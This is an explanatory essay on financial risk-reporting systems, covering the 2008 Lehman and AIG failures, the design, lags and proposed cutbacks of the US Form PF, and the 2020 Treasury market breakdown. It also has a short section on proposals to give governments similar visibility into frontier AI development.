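# Systemic-risk reporting in finance, medicine and biosecurity as a precedent for overseeing AI

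## What are risk-reporting systems for, and why are they proposed as a model for AI?

A risk-reporting system is a legal arrangement under which organisations such as firms, hospitals and laboratories tell a public authority about dangers they hold or come across. Governments set up such systems where no single organisation can see the whole of a risk. Hedge funds report their borrowing, drug companies report the side effects of their medicines, and laboratories register the dangerous pathogens they store. Researchers who want governments to know more about artificial intelligence (AI) have proposed similar duties for the companies that build it. Their proposals assume that an authority with better information will act earlier. The financial crisis of 2008 led to several of the systems now in use, so it is a good place to start examining that assumption.

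### What the authorities could not see in 2008

Lehman Brothers, a US investment bank, filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. It had 209 registered subsidiaries in 21 countries. Fleming and Sarkar, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, counted more than 900,000 Lehman derivatives contracts, whose payments depend on the price of something else, such as a bond or a currency. Investment banks published the number of their derivatives contracts and an estimate of their market value, but not the terms or the names of the other parties. According to *September 2008*, the Lehman chapter of the US government's 2011 Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission report, officials therefore could not work out who would owe how much to whom, or when the payments would be due.

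Officials noticed the gap in August but were wary of asking Lehman to fill it. Patrick Parkinson, a senior official at the Federal Reserve Board in Washington, worried that nobody could draw up a sensible plan for a Lehman failure without more information. His colleagues in New York had just met Lehman to ask for some, and the meeting had "caused a stir". They were "very reluctant" to request the master agreements, the framework contracts that would have shed light on Lehman's counterparties, because the request would send a "huge negative signal". Parkinson was still circulating a draft letter to Lehman's chief executive in September, shortly before the firm failed. This episode is one of the better arguments for standing reports, because a central bank can get information from a filing that every firm makes every quarter without signalling concern about any one of them.

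Some arithmetic shows why the missing list of creditors mattered. Suppose an investor buys bonds worth 100 with 2 of her own money and 98 she has borrowed. She is using leverage, which means holding assets worth more than one's own money by borrowing or using derivatives. If the bonds fall by 2%, they are worth only the 98 she owes, and her own money is gone.

She can get into trouble well before that point. Her loan is probably a repo, a short-term loan in which the borrower sells a bond to the lender and agrees to buy it back, often the next day. The lender has advanced 98 against bonds worth 100 and wants to keep that 2% cushion. If the bonds fall by 1%, to 99, the lender will lend only 97.02 against them, so it makes a margin call, a demand for more cash or collateral after prices move. Here it demands 0.98 in cash. If she has no spare cash, she must sell bonds. She has only 1 of her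 own money left, which can support a holding of 50, so she must sell 49 of the 99, about half of what she owns. If many investors hold the same bonds with the same leverage, their sales push the price down again and lead to more margin calls.

Derivatives can create the same leverage without a loan. If an investor deposits 2 against a contract that passes on the gain or loss on 100 of bonds, a 2% loss on the bonds wipes her out, yet her accounts show no debt of 98. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that in the years before 2008, leverage was often hidden in derivatives positions and off-balance-sheet entities. A lender to a firm with hidden leverage could see little beyond its own loan, which gave it good reason to pull out early. William Dudley of the New York Fed told the commission that at the first sign of trouble certain repo investors "tend to run rather than take the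 collateral".

The insurer American International Group (AIG) presented a different problem. Its subsidiary AIG Financial Products had sold credit default swaps, in which the seller collects a regular fee and compensates the buyer if a borrower defaults. Many of these swaps covered mortgage-related securities. As the securities lost value, the buyers demanded collateral, and any cut in AIG's own credit rating would bring more demands. ThinkAdvisor (2011) quotes the Democratic members of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission as saying that senior management did not know the terms and risks of a $79 billion exposure. The former director of AIG's supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, told the commission that as late as September 2008 he had "no clue" what the swap liability was. Yet AIG had published the total dollar amount of its swaps in its annual reports. The agency's examiners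 had also looked briefly at the portfolio a week before the bank Goldman Sachs made the first demand for collateral, and had judged the risk too small to measure.

The Federal Reserve did not directly supervise AIG. Together with the Treasury, it eventually made up to $182.3 billion available to the company, according to *Review of Federal Reserve System Financial Assistance to American International Group, Inc* (2011) by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. GAO found that warning signs had begun to appear a year before the rescue. One of its lessons was that officials should compile the information they need in advance.

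British officials had gaps of their own. Murphy and Westwood, in *Data gaps in the UK financial sector*, worked back from questions that UK policymakers had faced during the crisis to the data they had lacked. Asking the banks would not always have helped. As Haldane (2012), in *Towards a common financial language*, pointed out when he was the Bank of England's director for financial stability, few firms could quickly add up their own exposures. (He was speaking in support of the Legal Entity Identifier, a code that identifies one legal entity in financial data worldwide.)

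Missing information explains less of the financial crisis than the Lehman story suggests. *The Financial Crisis and Information Gaps* (2009), which the International Monetary Fund and the Financial Stability Board wrote for the G20 governments, states that a lack of proper statistics did not cause the crisis, though gaps left policymakers unprepared and hampered their response. The US inquiry was harsher, concluding that regulators "had ample power in many arenas and they chose not to use it".

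### Four kinds of system

Governments responded to the crisis partly by requiring much new reporting. Reporting systems in finance, medicine and biosecurity take four forms, each with a characteristic weakness.

A periodic report is due at fixed intervals, such as every quarter, whether or not anything has happened. It suits risks that build up slowly, because an analyst can compare one quarter with the last and one firm with another, but it quickly goes out of date once prices start to move. An event report is due within hours or days of a specified event, such as a large loss or an accident. It is faster, but only if someone recognises the event and admits that it meets the definition. A register lists who holds what, such as which laboratories keep a given pathogen. An inspector can use it to decide where to look, but it gives little indication of whether anything is going wrong there.

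The remaining form is a research office that pools data from many sources. The US example is the Office of Financial Research, which Congress created inside the Treasury in 2010. Brookings' *What is the Office of Financial Research?* explains that Congress did so because policymakers had discovered during the financial crisis how little they knew about finance outside the traditional banks. Such an office can add up positions that individual supervisors see only in part. It supplies data and analysis but leaves any action to others.

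Two properties matter in all four. The reporting perimeter is the legal line that determines which firms, activities or substances are covered by the duty to report. Much of what went wrong in 2008 lay outside it, in institutions and instruments that the IMF and FSB described as unregulated or lightly regulated. The filing lag is the time between the date the data describe and the date the authority receives them. If a fund's positions on 31 March reach the regulator on 30 May, the lag is 60 days, and an overnight repo loan will have come up for renewal about forty times. IMF and FSB staff noted that data on banks' cross-border exposures, which would have been useful during the crisis, came only after a long delay.

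### How the idea reached AI

AI visibility means a government's knowledge of which AI systems organisations are building and using, what those systems can do and what goes wrong with them. Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark, then at the AI company Anthropic, made an early and detailed case for it in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021). They argued that developments such as facial recognition and faked video kept surprising governments, although the underlying research had been under way for over a decade and much of it was public. They proposed that governments continually measure AI by tracking research papers, scores on standard tests, the computing power used to build new systems and the harms of products already in use. One of their examples was a 2019 exercise in which a US standards agency tested more than a hundred facial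 recognition systems and found large differences in accuracy between demographic groups.

Whittlestone and Clark's 2021 proposal cited inflation figures and traffic counts as precedents and did not ask companies to file anything. In a footnote, they say that governments would analyse what is commercially available and seek no information that an ordinary customer could not get, although elsewhere they allow for some confidential sharing of information about emerging security threats. Their proposal resembles a statistics office much more than it resembles hedge fund regulation. They predicted that without such an office, the gap in knowledge between governments and companies would widen, and nasty surprises would lead to hurried and uninformed lawmaking.

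*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) added the idea of compulsory reporting. The white paper had 24 authors, including Whittlestone and some who worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It covered only "frontier" models, meaning highly capable general-purpose systems that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. It argued that such capabilities can emerge unexpectedly during development, and that thieves can steal a model before its release. If so, monitoring products already on sale is too late. The paper proposed registration and reporting requirements to give regulators "visibility" into development, which could come from voluntary disclosure, mandatory reports, audits and protection for whistleblowers. It suggested that regulators might also require companies to report accidents above a certain severity. For mandatory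 reporting, it cited the annual and quarterly reports that US companies file under a 1934 securities law, with a note directing readers to the literature on the shortcomings of mandatory disclosure.

Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for regulatory use, and suggested the amount of computing power used in training as a first approximation. They also warned that a regulator's files on frontier models would need protection from hostile actors. If dangerous capabilities can go undetected, as they assume, a developer may be unable to report one because it does not know about it, much as banks in 2008 could not add up their own exposures.

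Since both papers were published, some reporting duties for AI developers have become law. The argument has also grown more urgent. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls for mandatory reporting of AI capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, arguing that a company could otherwise train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knew it existed. It concedes that the available tests often miss important capabilities.

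### Five tests, and why they are hard to apply

*The First Year*, a law review article on the Federal Reserve's role as emergency lender, has a section headed "Information Does Not Ensure Action". The history of 2008 bears that out, and it also shows that a warning can fail at quite different points between the firm and the decision. Five tests separate them:

- Was the risk inside the reporting perimeter? The names of Lehman's derivatives counterparties were not.
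- Did the report arrive in time to be of use? Parkinson's letter was still a draft in the month Lehman failed.
- Did the people who received the information understand it? AIG's supervisor had the swap total within reach and missed its meaning.
- Did anyone have the power to address the risk? This can stay in dispute for years. Money and Banking (2018) sets the testimony of Ben Bernanke, the Federal Reserve's chairman in 2008, that only an illegal act could have saved Lehman, beside the economist Laurence Ball's finding that the bank had ample collateral for a loan.
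- Did anyone act? Lehman's bankruptcy examiner told Congress, according to Courthouse News' *Collapse of Lehman Bros. Examined*, that regulators knew in June 2008 that the bank was counting risky securities towards its reserve of ready money, and "acquiesced".

More data would help a system that fails at the perimeter, but not one that passes the first four tests and fails the last.

These tests are hard to apply fairly because failures leave more evidence than successes. When a supervisor reads a filing and persuades the fund to borrow less, there is no bankruptcy or inquiry, and there may be no public record because many filings are confidential. Collapses produce thousands of pages of records. Still, the reporting system doesn't deserve credit for every quiet year, since some of those years were just lucky.

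Hindsight also distorts the record. In June 2008 the New York Fed's monitor inside Lehman reported "no adverse information" on the bank's ability to fund itself. Within about a week she reported that four institutions had trading issues with Lehman and had cut their exposure to it. Anyone who knows that Lehman failed will see the second report as the one that mattered, but officials at the time had to weigh both. According to Worth magazine, Bernanke told the inquiry that regulators could never have anticipated the "perfect storm" that hit them. The inquiry concluded that the crisis was avoidable. Its list of ignored warnings is long and mostly persuasive, but the inquiry compiled it knowing which warnings had come true.

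A filing should also be judged by what it adds to the market gossip, press reports and published accounts that officials already have. In August 2008 a New York Fed analyst wrote an internal assessment of AIG's weak points, including the collateral it would owe after a downgrade. Four days later Goldman Sachs sent its clients a report that covered much of the same material. Goldman was not an ordinary outsider, since it was one of the firms demanding collateral from AIG, but the comparison suggests that official access gave the New York Fed very little lead.

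Finally, data can be worth collecting even if it doesn't help anyone respond faster in an emergency. The New York Fed's general counsel told the inquiry that policymakers in the crisis usually acted "with little time and imperfect information" (Baxter 2010), and a quarterly filing will seldom change that. But the filing may still help a regulator decide, two years later, how much extra collateral repo lenders should demand. The New York Fed also now uses data from the Office of Financial Research, among other sources, to calculate a benchmark interest rate, a benefit unrelated to early warning.

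## What does Form PF tell US regulators about hedge funds, and how quickly?

Form PF is the confidential form on which investment advisers report to US regulators about the hedge funds and other private funds they manage. It came out of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress's main response to the financial crisis. The act required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises investment advisers, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which supervises derivatives markets, to design the form together. They had to consult the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of senior regulators who look for threats to the financial system as a whole. Hester Peirce (2026), an SEC commissioner until October 2026, described informing the council as the law's "primary objective".

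A private fund takes money from a limited number of investors, or only from wealthy and institutional ones, and makes no public offering, so most of the rules for mutual funds don't apply to it. A hedge fund is a private fund that typically borrows, trades derivatives or bets on falling prices. Before Form PF, regulators relied largely on commercial databases. According to the SEC's *Annual Staff Report Relating to the Use of Form PF Data* (2025), these covered only funds that chose to report and were not representative of the industry.

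### What advisers report

The firm that manages a private fund's money, called its adviser, files Form PF. An adviser registered with the SEC must file if it and its related firms manage at least $150 million in private funds. In the first quarter of 2025, 3,999 advisers reported on 54,039 funds with $25.5 trillion in gross assets, according to the CFTC and SEC's *Form PF; Reporting Requirements for All Filers* (2026), a proposal to cut the form back. Most advisers file once a year, with general information such as each fund's size, borrowing and types of investor. Advisers to hedge funds also report the funds' strategies, exposures and counterparties.

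Large hedge fund advisers file every quarter and in much more detail. An adviser counts as large if it manages at least $1.5 billion in hedge funds, including at least one "qualifying" fund with net assets of $500 million or more. There were 617 such advisers in early 2025, and their 2,076 qualifying funds held about 85% of the hedge fund assets reported on Form PF. For each qualifying fund, the adviser reports exposures, trading, risk measures, sources of finance and information about investors.

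An analyst can use these answers to measure leverage in two ways. The first is to divide a fund's gross assets by its net assets, which are what remains after debts. Hedge funds reported $12.59 trillion gross and $5.42 trillion net, or about $2.30 of assets for every dollar of investors' money. The second is to compare investors' money with notional exposure, the value of the assets on which a fund gains or loses. This measure also includes the leverage in derivatives.

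SEC staff also use the filings to examine a fund's liquidity, meaning how quickly it can sell its assets, how soon its investors can withdraw and how long its lenders have committed their money. A fund that needs a month to sell its bonds but borrows overnight is vulnerable even if it is profitable.

The counterparty answers help with part of the problem that officials faced with Lehman. If a large bank got into trouble today, regulators could search the filings for hedge funds that named it as a major lender or trading partner. The list would be incomplete, because hedge funds are only some of a bank's counterparties, and it would be some months out of date.

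### Who can see the filings

Advisers submit Form PF through an electronic system run by the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the brokerage industry's own regulator. Within the SEC, only authorised staff who need the data for their work may see it. The SEC passes the data to the oversight council through the Office of Financial Research, and also shares it with the CFTC and the Federal Reserve Board. The public gets a quarterly set of statistics in which staff have combined or masked the figures so that nobody can identify an adviser's trading. (Advisers file a separate public form with basic facts about themselves and their funds.)

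This secrecy makes sense because if a fund had to announce publicly that it could not meet a margin call, its other lenders would rush to pull their money. But it also makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the filings lead to action. According to the SEC staff report, the data helps examiners choose which advisers to visit and helps staff check claims in the financial press. The report's examples of the data informing policy include monitoring hedge funds' exposure to risky corporate loans and writing amendments to Form PF itself. None of those policy examples describes a fund that borrowed less after a supervisor read its filing.

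### How old the data is

Large hedge fund advisers have 60 days after the end of each quarter to file Form PF. If a fund opens a position on 2 January, the adviser can wait until 30 May to file, 60 days after the quarter ends on 31 March. The SEC may therefore first learn of the position 148 days after the fund opened it, and 88 of those days pass before the quarter ends.

The data keeps aging until the next filing arrives. The filing for the quarter ending on 30 June is not due until 29 August, so on 28 August an official may still be working with figures for 31 March, which are 150 days old. Large advisers report some figures for each month, which lets an analyst later date a change more precisely, but these figures arrive no sooner than the rest. A position that a fund opens on 2 January and closes on 20 January may never appear in month-end exposures.

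The delay is longer for smaller advisers, who file annually. If such an adviser's financial year ends on 31 December, a position opened on 2 January first appears in the figures for that date, 363 days later, and the adviser then needs time to prepare the filing.

A five-month delay hardly matters for tracking a rise in borrowing over several years, but it makes the filings nearly useless as a guide to current positions during a run. When the US Treasury market broke down in March 2020, the first-quarter filings were not due until the end of May.

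### The 72-hour reports

The SEC tried to fix this by adding event reports. It first proposed them in *Amendments to Form PF To Require Current Reporting* (2022), with a deadline of one business day. The final rule of 2023 gave large hedge fund advisers more time to check their facts. They must report certain events at their qualifying funds "as soon as practicable, but no later than 72 hours" afterwards. The triggers are:

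- extraordinary investment losses
- increases in the margin or collateral that the fund must post
- a margin default, or a finding that the fund cannot meet a margin call
- a default by one of the fund's counterparties
- the end or material restriction of the fund's relationship with a prime broker, the bank that lends to it and handles its trades
- a serious disruption to operations such as trading, valuation or risk management
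- heavy withdrawals by investors
- inability to pay investors who want their money back, or a suspension of withdrawals for more than five business days in a row.

Officials who receive several event reports in the same week could see that a problem has spread beyond one fund. But the reports are more useful for containing a crisis than for preventing one, because most of the triggers involve damage that has already happened, and an overnight repo loan can come up for renewal three times in the 72 hours allowed for filing.

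Event reporting can also miss highly leveraged funds, because the $500 million threshold for a qualifying fund counts net assets. A fund with $400 million of its investors' money that borrowed $98 of every $100 it invested would own $20 billion of bonds, but its adviser would owe no event report if it failed. The example is extreme, but the CFTC and SEC seem aware of the problem. They asked for comments on how to make sure that highly leveraged funds report in detail every quarter.

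### Amendments that have yet to take effect

In February 2024 the two agencies adopted a much larger set of changes, partly to fix weaknesses in the data. Some of these weaknesses came from master-feeder arrangements, in which several "feeder" funds collect money from different investors and put it into a single "master" fund that does the trading. Some advisers reported the arrangement as one fund, while others reported each part separately. This hid differences in leverage and made complex funds hard to compare. The amendments generally required separate reports. They also required more detail on counterparties, exposures to particular assets and the entities through which funds trade.

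Advisers have not yet had to comply with the 2024 amendments to Form PF. The original deadline was 12 March 2025. The agencies moved it to 12 June 2025 because it fell awkwardly within the reporting cycle, and then, one day before the new deadline, to 1 October 2025. In September 2025 they moved it to 1 October 2026 to allow for a review of the whole form. President Trump had told agencies in January 2025 to consider postponing and reviewing new rules. On 31 August 2026 the SEC and CFTC announced a fourth postponement, to 1 July 2027. SEC chairman Paul Atkins called it "a short extension", according to the National Law Review's *SEC and CFTC Further Extend Compliance Date for 2024 Form PF Amendments* (2026). If that deadline holds, the first filings under the amendments will come more than three years after their adoption.

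In *Form PF; Reporting Requirements for All Filers and Large Hedge Fund Advisers* (2026), the notice of the latest delay, the agencies acknowledge that regulators will lack the new information if significant market events occur in the meantime. They accepted this to spare advisers the expense of preparing for requirements that might soon disappear.

### The proposal to cut the form back

In April 2026, the CFTC and SEC proposed removing many of those requirements, along with some older ones, and raising the two main thresholds. The table gives their estimates of the effect, based on data for early 2025.

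| | Current rule | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for filing at all | $150 million | $1 billion |
| Advisers filing | 3,999 | about 2,280 |
| Private funds on the form | 54,039 | 44,312 |
| Share of private fund gross assets on the form | 96% | 94% |
| Threshold for a large hedge fund adviser | $1.5 billion | $10 billion |
| Share of hedge fund advisers that count as large | 26% | 9% |
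| Share of hedge fund gross assets that large advisers report quarterly | 92% | 81% |

Raising the filing threshold would release 43% of filers but remove only about 2% of the assets from the form. (The proposal puts this loss at $510 million in one place. Its own totals imply $510 billion.)

The second change matters more for financial stability. It would remove about 11% of hedge fund assets, roughly $1.4 trillion, from large advisers' quarterly filings. Nearly two-thirds of the advisers now classed as large would file annually instead, without the detailed section on each qualifying fund, and would stop filing event reports. Regulators would still receive data on most of this money, but up to a year later and in less detail.

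### What the proposal shows about the quality of the data

The CFTC and SEC justified their proposal to drop questions from Form PF by explaining what was wrong with the answers, so the proposal is unusually frank about the reporting system's defects. Regulators who want to cut a form have reason to emphasise its defects, but the examples are specific, and some of the complaints predate the present SEC leadership.

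A firm that receives a bond as collateral can often pledge it again, so several firms may depend on the same bond. Since 2011, advisers to qualifying funds have had to report how much collateral could be reused, which regulators hoped would show how closely funds and banks were connected. In 2024 the agencies decided to drop the part of the question about collateral that funds hand over, because it is commonly held in pooled accounts that advisers cannot see into. They kept the part about collateral that funds receive, but those answers were poor too. Contracts often limit reuse to a percentage of what the fund owes, not a percentage of the collateral, and advisers typically gave rough estimates such as "0%" or "100%". For the pooled accounts, at least, it would probably have been better to ask the banks that run them.

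Advisers disagreed about when a fund was "unable to pay" an investor, which was the trigger for reports on withdrawals. For example, some funds routinely pay departing investors in securities instead of cash, and advisers asked whether that counted. Because some interpreted the trigger broadly and others narrowly, the SEC could not compare the reports and found them generally unhelpful.

Reports on private equity funds, which buy whole companies or large stakes in them, were clear enough but not very informative. Since 2023, the funds' advisers have had to report certain events, such as investors removing the firm that runs a fund, within 60 days of the end of the quarter. After more than two years, the SEC concluded that these events mostly reflected the circumstances of individual firms and revealed little about wider danger. It had also received relatively few reports.

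In all three cases the firms were required to report and generally did. The problem arose at the third test, because officials could not learn much from what they received. SEC staff try to improve data quality by contacting advisers whose figures look wrong or whose filings are missing, and in 2018 the SEC announced settlements with 13 advisers who had repeatedly failed to file. But these efforts do not help when the adviser lacks the information or the question is ambiguous.

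### The arguments over the cuts

Atkins, quoted by the law firm Orrick (2026), said that earlier amendments had burdened advisers "often without a commensurate benefit to regulators' use of the collected data". The collateral question supports his view, as does the industry's growth. Gross assets reported on Form PF rose from $8 trillion in 2013 to over $25 trillion in 2025, while the thresholds did not change. In 2011 the agencies set the threshold for large hedge fund advisers at $1.5 billion because it captured just over 80% of the industry's assets. A threshold of $10 billion would capture about the same share today.

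Industry groups have objected mainly to the practical burden. MFA, a trade association of more than 180 fund managers according to its *Form PF Comment Letter* (2026), was among those that had already objected to the 2024 rules on feeder funds. Filers told SEC staff that separate reports would multiply the data they had to collect and would not match the way they manage risk. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the law firm Ropes & Gray went further, asking the SEC to rewrite its definition of "hedge fund" before it settles the new requirements, according to Law360's *SEC Pressed To Curtail Hedge Fund, VC Reporting Rules*.

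The agencies themselves make much of the case against the cuts. They warn that too high a threshold could leave them with an unrepresentative group of funds, make them miss new trends and delay warnings of stress. They admit that they cannot quantify any increase in systemic risk, although they expect it to be small. They base that expectation largely on the share of assets that would still be reported on the form, which is an imperfect guide because fifty medium-sized funds with the same leveraged trade can cause the same wave of forced sales as one giant fund. An intermediate threshold of $5 billion would have kept 86% of hedge fund assets in quarterly filings while exempting almost half of the large advisers.

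The savings from the higher filing threshold are also modest. The CFTC and SEC estimate that a smaller adviser spends about $8,700 a year on Form PF. At that rate, the roughly 1,700 advisers who would no longer file, each managing at least $150 million, would together save about $15 million a year.

The plan to abolish event reports on margin defaults is harder to defend. In 2023 the SEC refused to limit these reports to large defaults because it could lose early information about contagion. It now argues that a serious default will usually show up in the reports on extraordinary losses or margin increases, and that watching for defaults of any size burdens advisers. Both points are reasonable, but a fund whose cash is tied up elsewhere can miss a margin call before it has suffered an extraordinary loss. The SEC asked whether it should instead set a minimum size for reportable defaults, which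 would remove most of the burden and keep the early warning.

The agencies had adopted no final rule by early October 2026. The National Law Review's *Regulatory Update and Recent SEC Actions* (2026) notes that Peirce's resignation that month left the SEC with two of its five commissioners. The Alternative Investment Management Association, another industry group, expects the agencies to settle the new requirements by the end of June 2027, according to Chief Investment Officer's *SEC, CFTC Delay Hedge Fund Reporting Updates to 2027* (2026). Until then, advisers will keep using the older form, which treats master-feeder funds inconsistently and includes a question about reused collateral.

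## Did Form PF help when the Treasury market broke down in 2020 and came under strain in 2025?

The US government borrows by selling bonds called Treasuries, and lenders use Treasury prices as the starting point for pricing most other debt. In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, investors found some Treasuries very hard to sell, and the Federal Reserve (the Fed) stepped in to buy them. Hedge funds were among the sellers, and their Form PF filings had shown their positions growing for two years. But the filings covering the breakdown were not due until it was over. Hedge funds sold again when the market came under strain in April 2025, and the filings were again months behind.

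### How the basis trade works

A Treasury future is a contract to buy or sell a Treasury at a fixed price on a later date. Mutual funds and pension funds buy futures because they can profit from a rise in bond prices without paying for the bonds up front. Their demand tends to push the futures price slightly above the cost of buying a bond and holding it until delivery. In the basis trade, a hedge fund buys the bond with borrowed money and sells the future, in order to pocket the difference. With invented but plausible numbers, it works like this:

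1. The fund buys a bond for 100, paying 2 from its own money and borrowing 98 through a repo loan.
2. It sells a future that obliges it to deliver the bond in three months for 100.50, and deposits 1 with the futures exchange as margin.
3. It renews the repo loan, often daily, until delivery. After counting the interest that the bond pays, the loan costs it 0.40.
4. It delivers the bond, collects 100.50, repays the lender and keeps 0.10.

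A profit of 0.10 is a return of only 0.1% on the full 100, but 3.3% in three months on the 3 that the fund put in. Some funds borrow even more heavily. In *Inside the bond market's $800 billion 'murder mystery'* (2025), Fortune journalist McKenna put their leverage at up to 50 or 100 times.

Whether bond prices rise or fall matters little to the fund, because a loss on the bond normally comes with a gain on the future. But the fund can run short of cash if the gap between the two prices widens before delivery. Suppose the bond falls to 99 while the future stays at 100.50. The fund will still collect 100.50 if it can wait until delivery, but its repo lender makes a margin call for 0.98. If the exchange also doubles its margin because prices have become volatile, the fund needs another 1. The fund, which put in 3, must then find 1.98 more at once.

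A fund without that much spare cash has to close some of the trade by selling bonds and buying back futures. This pushes the bond price down and the futures price up, which widens the gap for every other fund with the same trade.

### What the filings showed, and when

In *Sizing hedge funds' Treasury market activities and holdings*, Federal Reserve Board economists Banegas, Monin and Petrasek (2021) used Form PF to trace the build-up. They report that large hedge funds' gross Treasury exposure (bets on rising prices plus bets on falling ones) doubled between early 2018 and February 2020 to $2.4 trillion. They attribute most of the growth to the basis trade. The government was borrowing more after the tax cuts of 2017, and asset managers wanted more futures. Banks and brokers, which faced tighter capital rules, left much of the other side of the trade to hedge funds.

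The timeline below sets their figures beside the Fed's actions.

| Date | Form PF | Market events and Fed action |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2018 | Treasury exposure starts to climb. First-quarter filings are due on 30 May. | Government borrowing rises. |
| About 29 February 2020 | Filings for the end of 2019 are due. Large funds held over $1 trillion of Treasuries, 72% more than in early 2018. | Investors begin to rush for cash. |
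| 3 March 2020 | The latest figures are for 31 December. | The Fed cuts its interest rate by half a percentage point. |
| 12–13 March 2020 | The latest figures are for 31 December. | The Fed offers large repo loans, then buys $37 billion of Treasuries in a day. |
| 15 March 2020 | The latest figures are for 31 December. | The Fed announces purchases of at least $500 billion of Treasuries and $200 billion of mortgage securities. |
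| 31 March 2020 | Gross exposure has fallen by $426 billion in a month, but the filings are not yet due. | Fed purchases continue. |
| 30 May 2020 | First-quarter filings are due, covering the February peak and the March sales. | The Treasury market is working again. |

The filing lag explains why officials could not follow the March sales through Form PF, but it is a poor excuse for missing the build-up in hedge funds' Treasury holdings. Those holdings peaked at about $1.1 trillion in February 2020, and the filings due at the end of that month already showed more than $1 trillion. Anyone comparing the filings quarter by quarter could have seen the rise in 2018 and 2019. Banegas and colleagues do not say whether anyone at the Fed or the SEC noticed it, or how they interpreted it.

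The basis trade would have been hard to recognise in the 2019 filings, because Form PF combined bonds and derivatives in a single figure for Treasury exposure and did not separate repo loans secured on Treasuries from other repo loans. A basis trade of 100 appears on the form as 100 of long exposure, 100 of short exposure and 100 of repo borrowing. A bet on the price difference between two bonds looks much the same, except that the fund also reports 100 of repo lending, because it must obtain the bond it sells short. The Fed's economists therefore classed a fund as a likely basis trader if its net repo borrowing rose and fell with its matched long and short positions. They ran this test on data from January 2018 to February 2020 and published it in 2021. An analyst in mid-2019 would have had a shorter run of data, though probably enough to justify some follow-up calls.

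Another clue came from public CFTC data, which showed leveraged funds selling more and more Treasury futures over the same period. Form PF added information about the borrowing behind the trade and showed how few funds were making it. In early 2020, 50 funds held 85% of the gross exposure, although they managed only 12% of large hedge funds' net assets.

### Why the Fed intervened

The Federal Reserve releases transcripts of its policy meetings after about five years, so those for 2020 became public only in January 2026, as Axios' *New 2020 transcripts show Fed's pandemic response* (2026) reported. They are a good record of what officials knew at the time. In the Fed's *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee on March 15, 2020*, Lorie Logan, who managed its bond portfolio, explained why she wanted to buy Treasuries on a huge scale. She drew on market prices and her staff's conversations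 with dealers, the banks and brokers that buy bonds from some clients and sell them to others. Several dealers had said they were no longer making a market in "off-the-run" Treasuries, the older issues that trade less than the newest ones.

Logan named three groups of sellers: reserve managers, such as foreign central banks, that wanted cash; hedge funds that faced margin calls or wanted to cut their leverage; and asset managers that were rebalancing their portfolios. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2020), published that spring, mentions the sales in the corresponding passage but does not identify the sellers. Logan's briefing did not mention Form PF. The Fed had learned within days that hedge funds were selling, from the dealers who were buying their bonds, about eleven weeks before the filings were due.

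The Fed found its remedy partly by trial and error. It first offered dealers large repo loans so that they could finance more bonds. Dealers took only about $100 billion, because they were reluctant to hold more bonds even with cheap loans. So on 13 March the Fed bought $37 billion of Treasuries, which Logan described as three times the previous daily record. That helped only a little, so she proposed much larger purchases.

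Fresher filings would probably not have changed this choice, since the Fed wanted to buy bonds from dealers regardless of who had sold them to the dealers, but they might have helped it decide how much to buy. Logan told her colleagues that there was "a lot of uncertainty" about the amount and that the problem could grow in the coming days. An estimate of how many more bonds hedge funds might have to sell would have been useful, and even the filings for the end of 2019 could have provided a rough one.

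### What researchers learned from the filings afterwards

Form PF proved much more useful to researchers afterward than it had been during the emergency. In *Hedge Fund Treasury Trading and Funding Fragility*, Kruttli, Monin and colleagues (2021) used its data on individual funds' exposures, cash and borrowing, including how much they had borrowed from particular lenders. They compared basis traders with other funds that traded Treasuries, funds whose investors could withdraw quickly with those whose investors could not, and heavily regulated dealers with other lenders.

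The average fund that traded Treasuries lost 7% in March 2020 and cut its Treasury exposure by close to 20%. Basis traders faced more pressure from margin calls and cut the most. Surprisingly, repo volumes and the extra collateral that lenders required hardly changed, and the large regulated dealers lent disproportionately more than other creditors. Few investors withdrew, yet the funds ended the turmoil with 20% more cash, and those whose investors could leave at short notice built up more.

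The filings suggest that most funds kept their credit and sold anyway, which complicates the usual explanation that lenders pulled out. Some funds may well have had trouble with lenders. Institutional Investor reported that the Financial Stability Board, a global group of finance officials, had found that some basis traders struggled to renew their funding. *LTCM Redux?* (Kruttli, Monin and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the study, points to the funds' own risk limits. A fund caps its estimated losses in a bad period, and when prices become volatile the estimate can reach the cap even if no lender pulls out. A supervisor watching only for lenders to pull out would have missed this pressure to sell.

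The evidence is limited because the figures are monthly. The Fed's big purchases began in mid-March, so a fund's borrowing on 31 March reflects both the panic and the two weeks of calmer lending that followed the purchases. Funding could have tightened sharply for several days with little effect on the monthly figures.

Researchers also disagree about how much the hedge funds mattered. Marco Di Maggio, a finance professor at Harvard, argued that they were too small to have been the main cause. According to Institutional Investor, he calculated that hedge funds accounted for only 4% to 9% of Treasury trading and 12% to 15% of futures trading. Funds of the kind that do basis trades reportedly sold almost $90 billion of Treasuries in March, while net outflows from foreign holders were $260.4 billion. He also put these funds' average leverage at only about 3.

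The filings partly support him. Banegas and colleagues estimate that large hedge funds sold $173 billion of Treasuries in March, nearly twice the figure Di Maggio used, and that funds that were probably basis traders sold $148 billion of that. But they judged the sales "not outsized". Over the whole first quarter, mutual funds sold $266 billion, foreign official holders almost $178 billion and households $152 billion. Hedge funds sold 17% of their holdings, mutual funds 20% and foreign official holders 4%.

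Di Maggio's point about leverage is weaker because it relies on an average, and the 50 funds with most of the Treasury exposure were far more leveraged than the typical large hedge fund. His comparison of volumes also leaves out how much room dealers had for more bonds. When they have almost none left, another $100 billion of sales can do more damage than the first $100 billion did, whoever the seller is.

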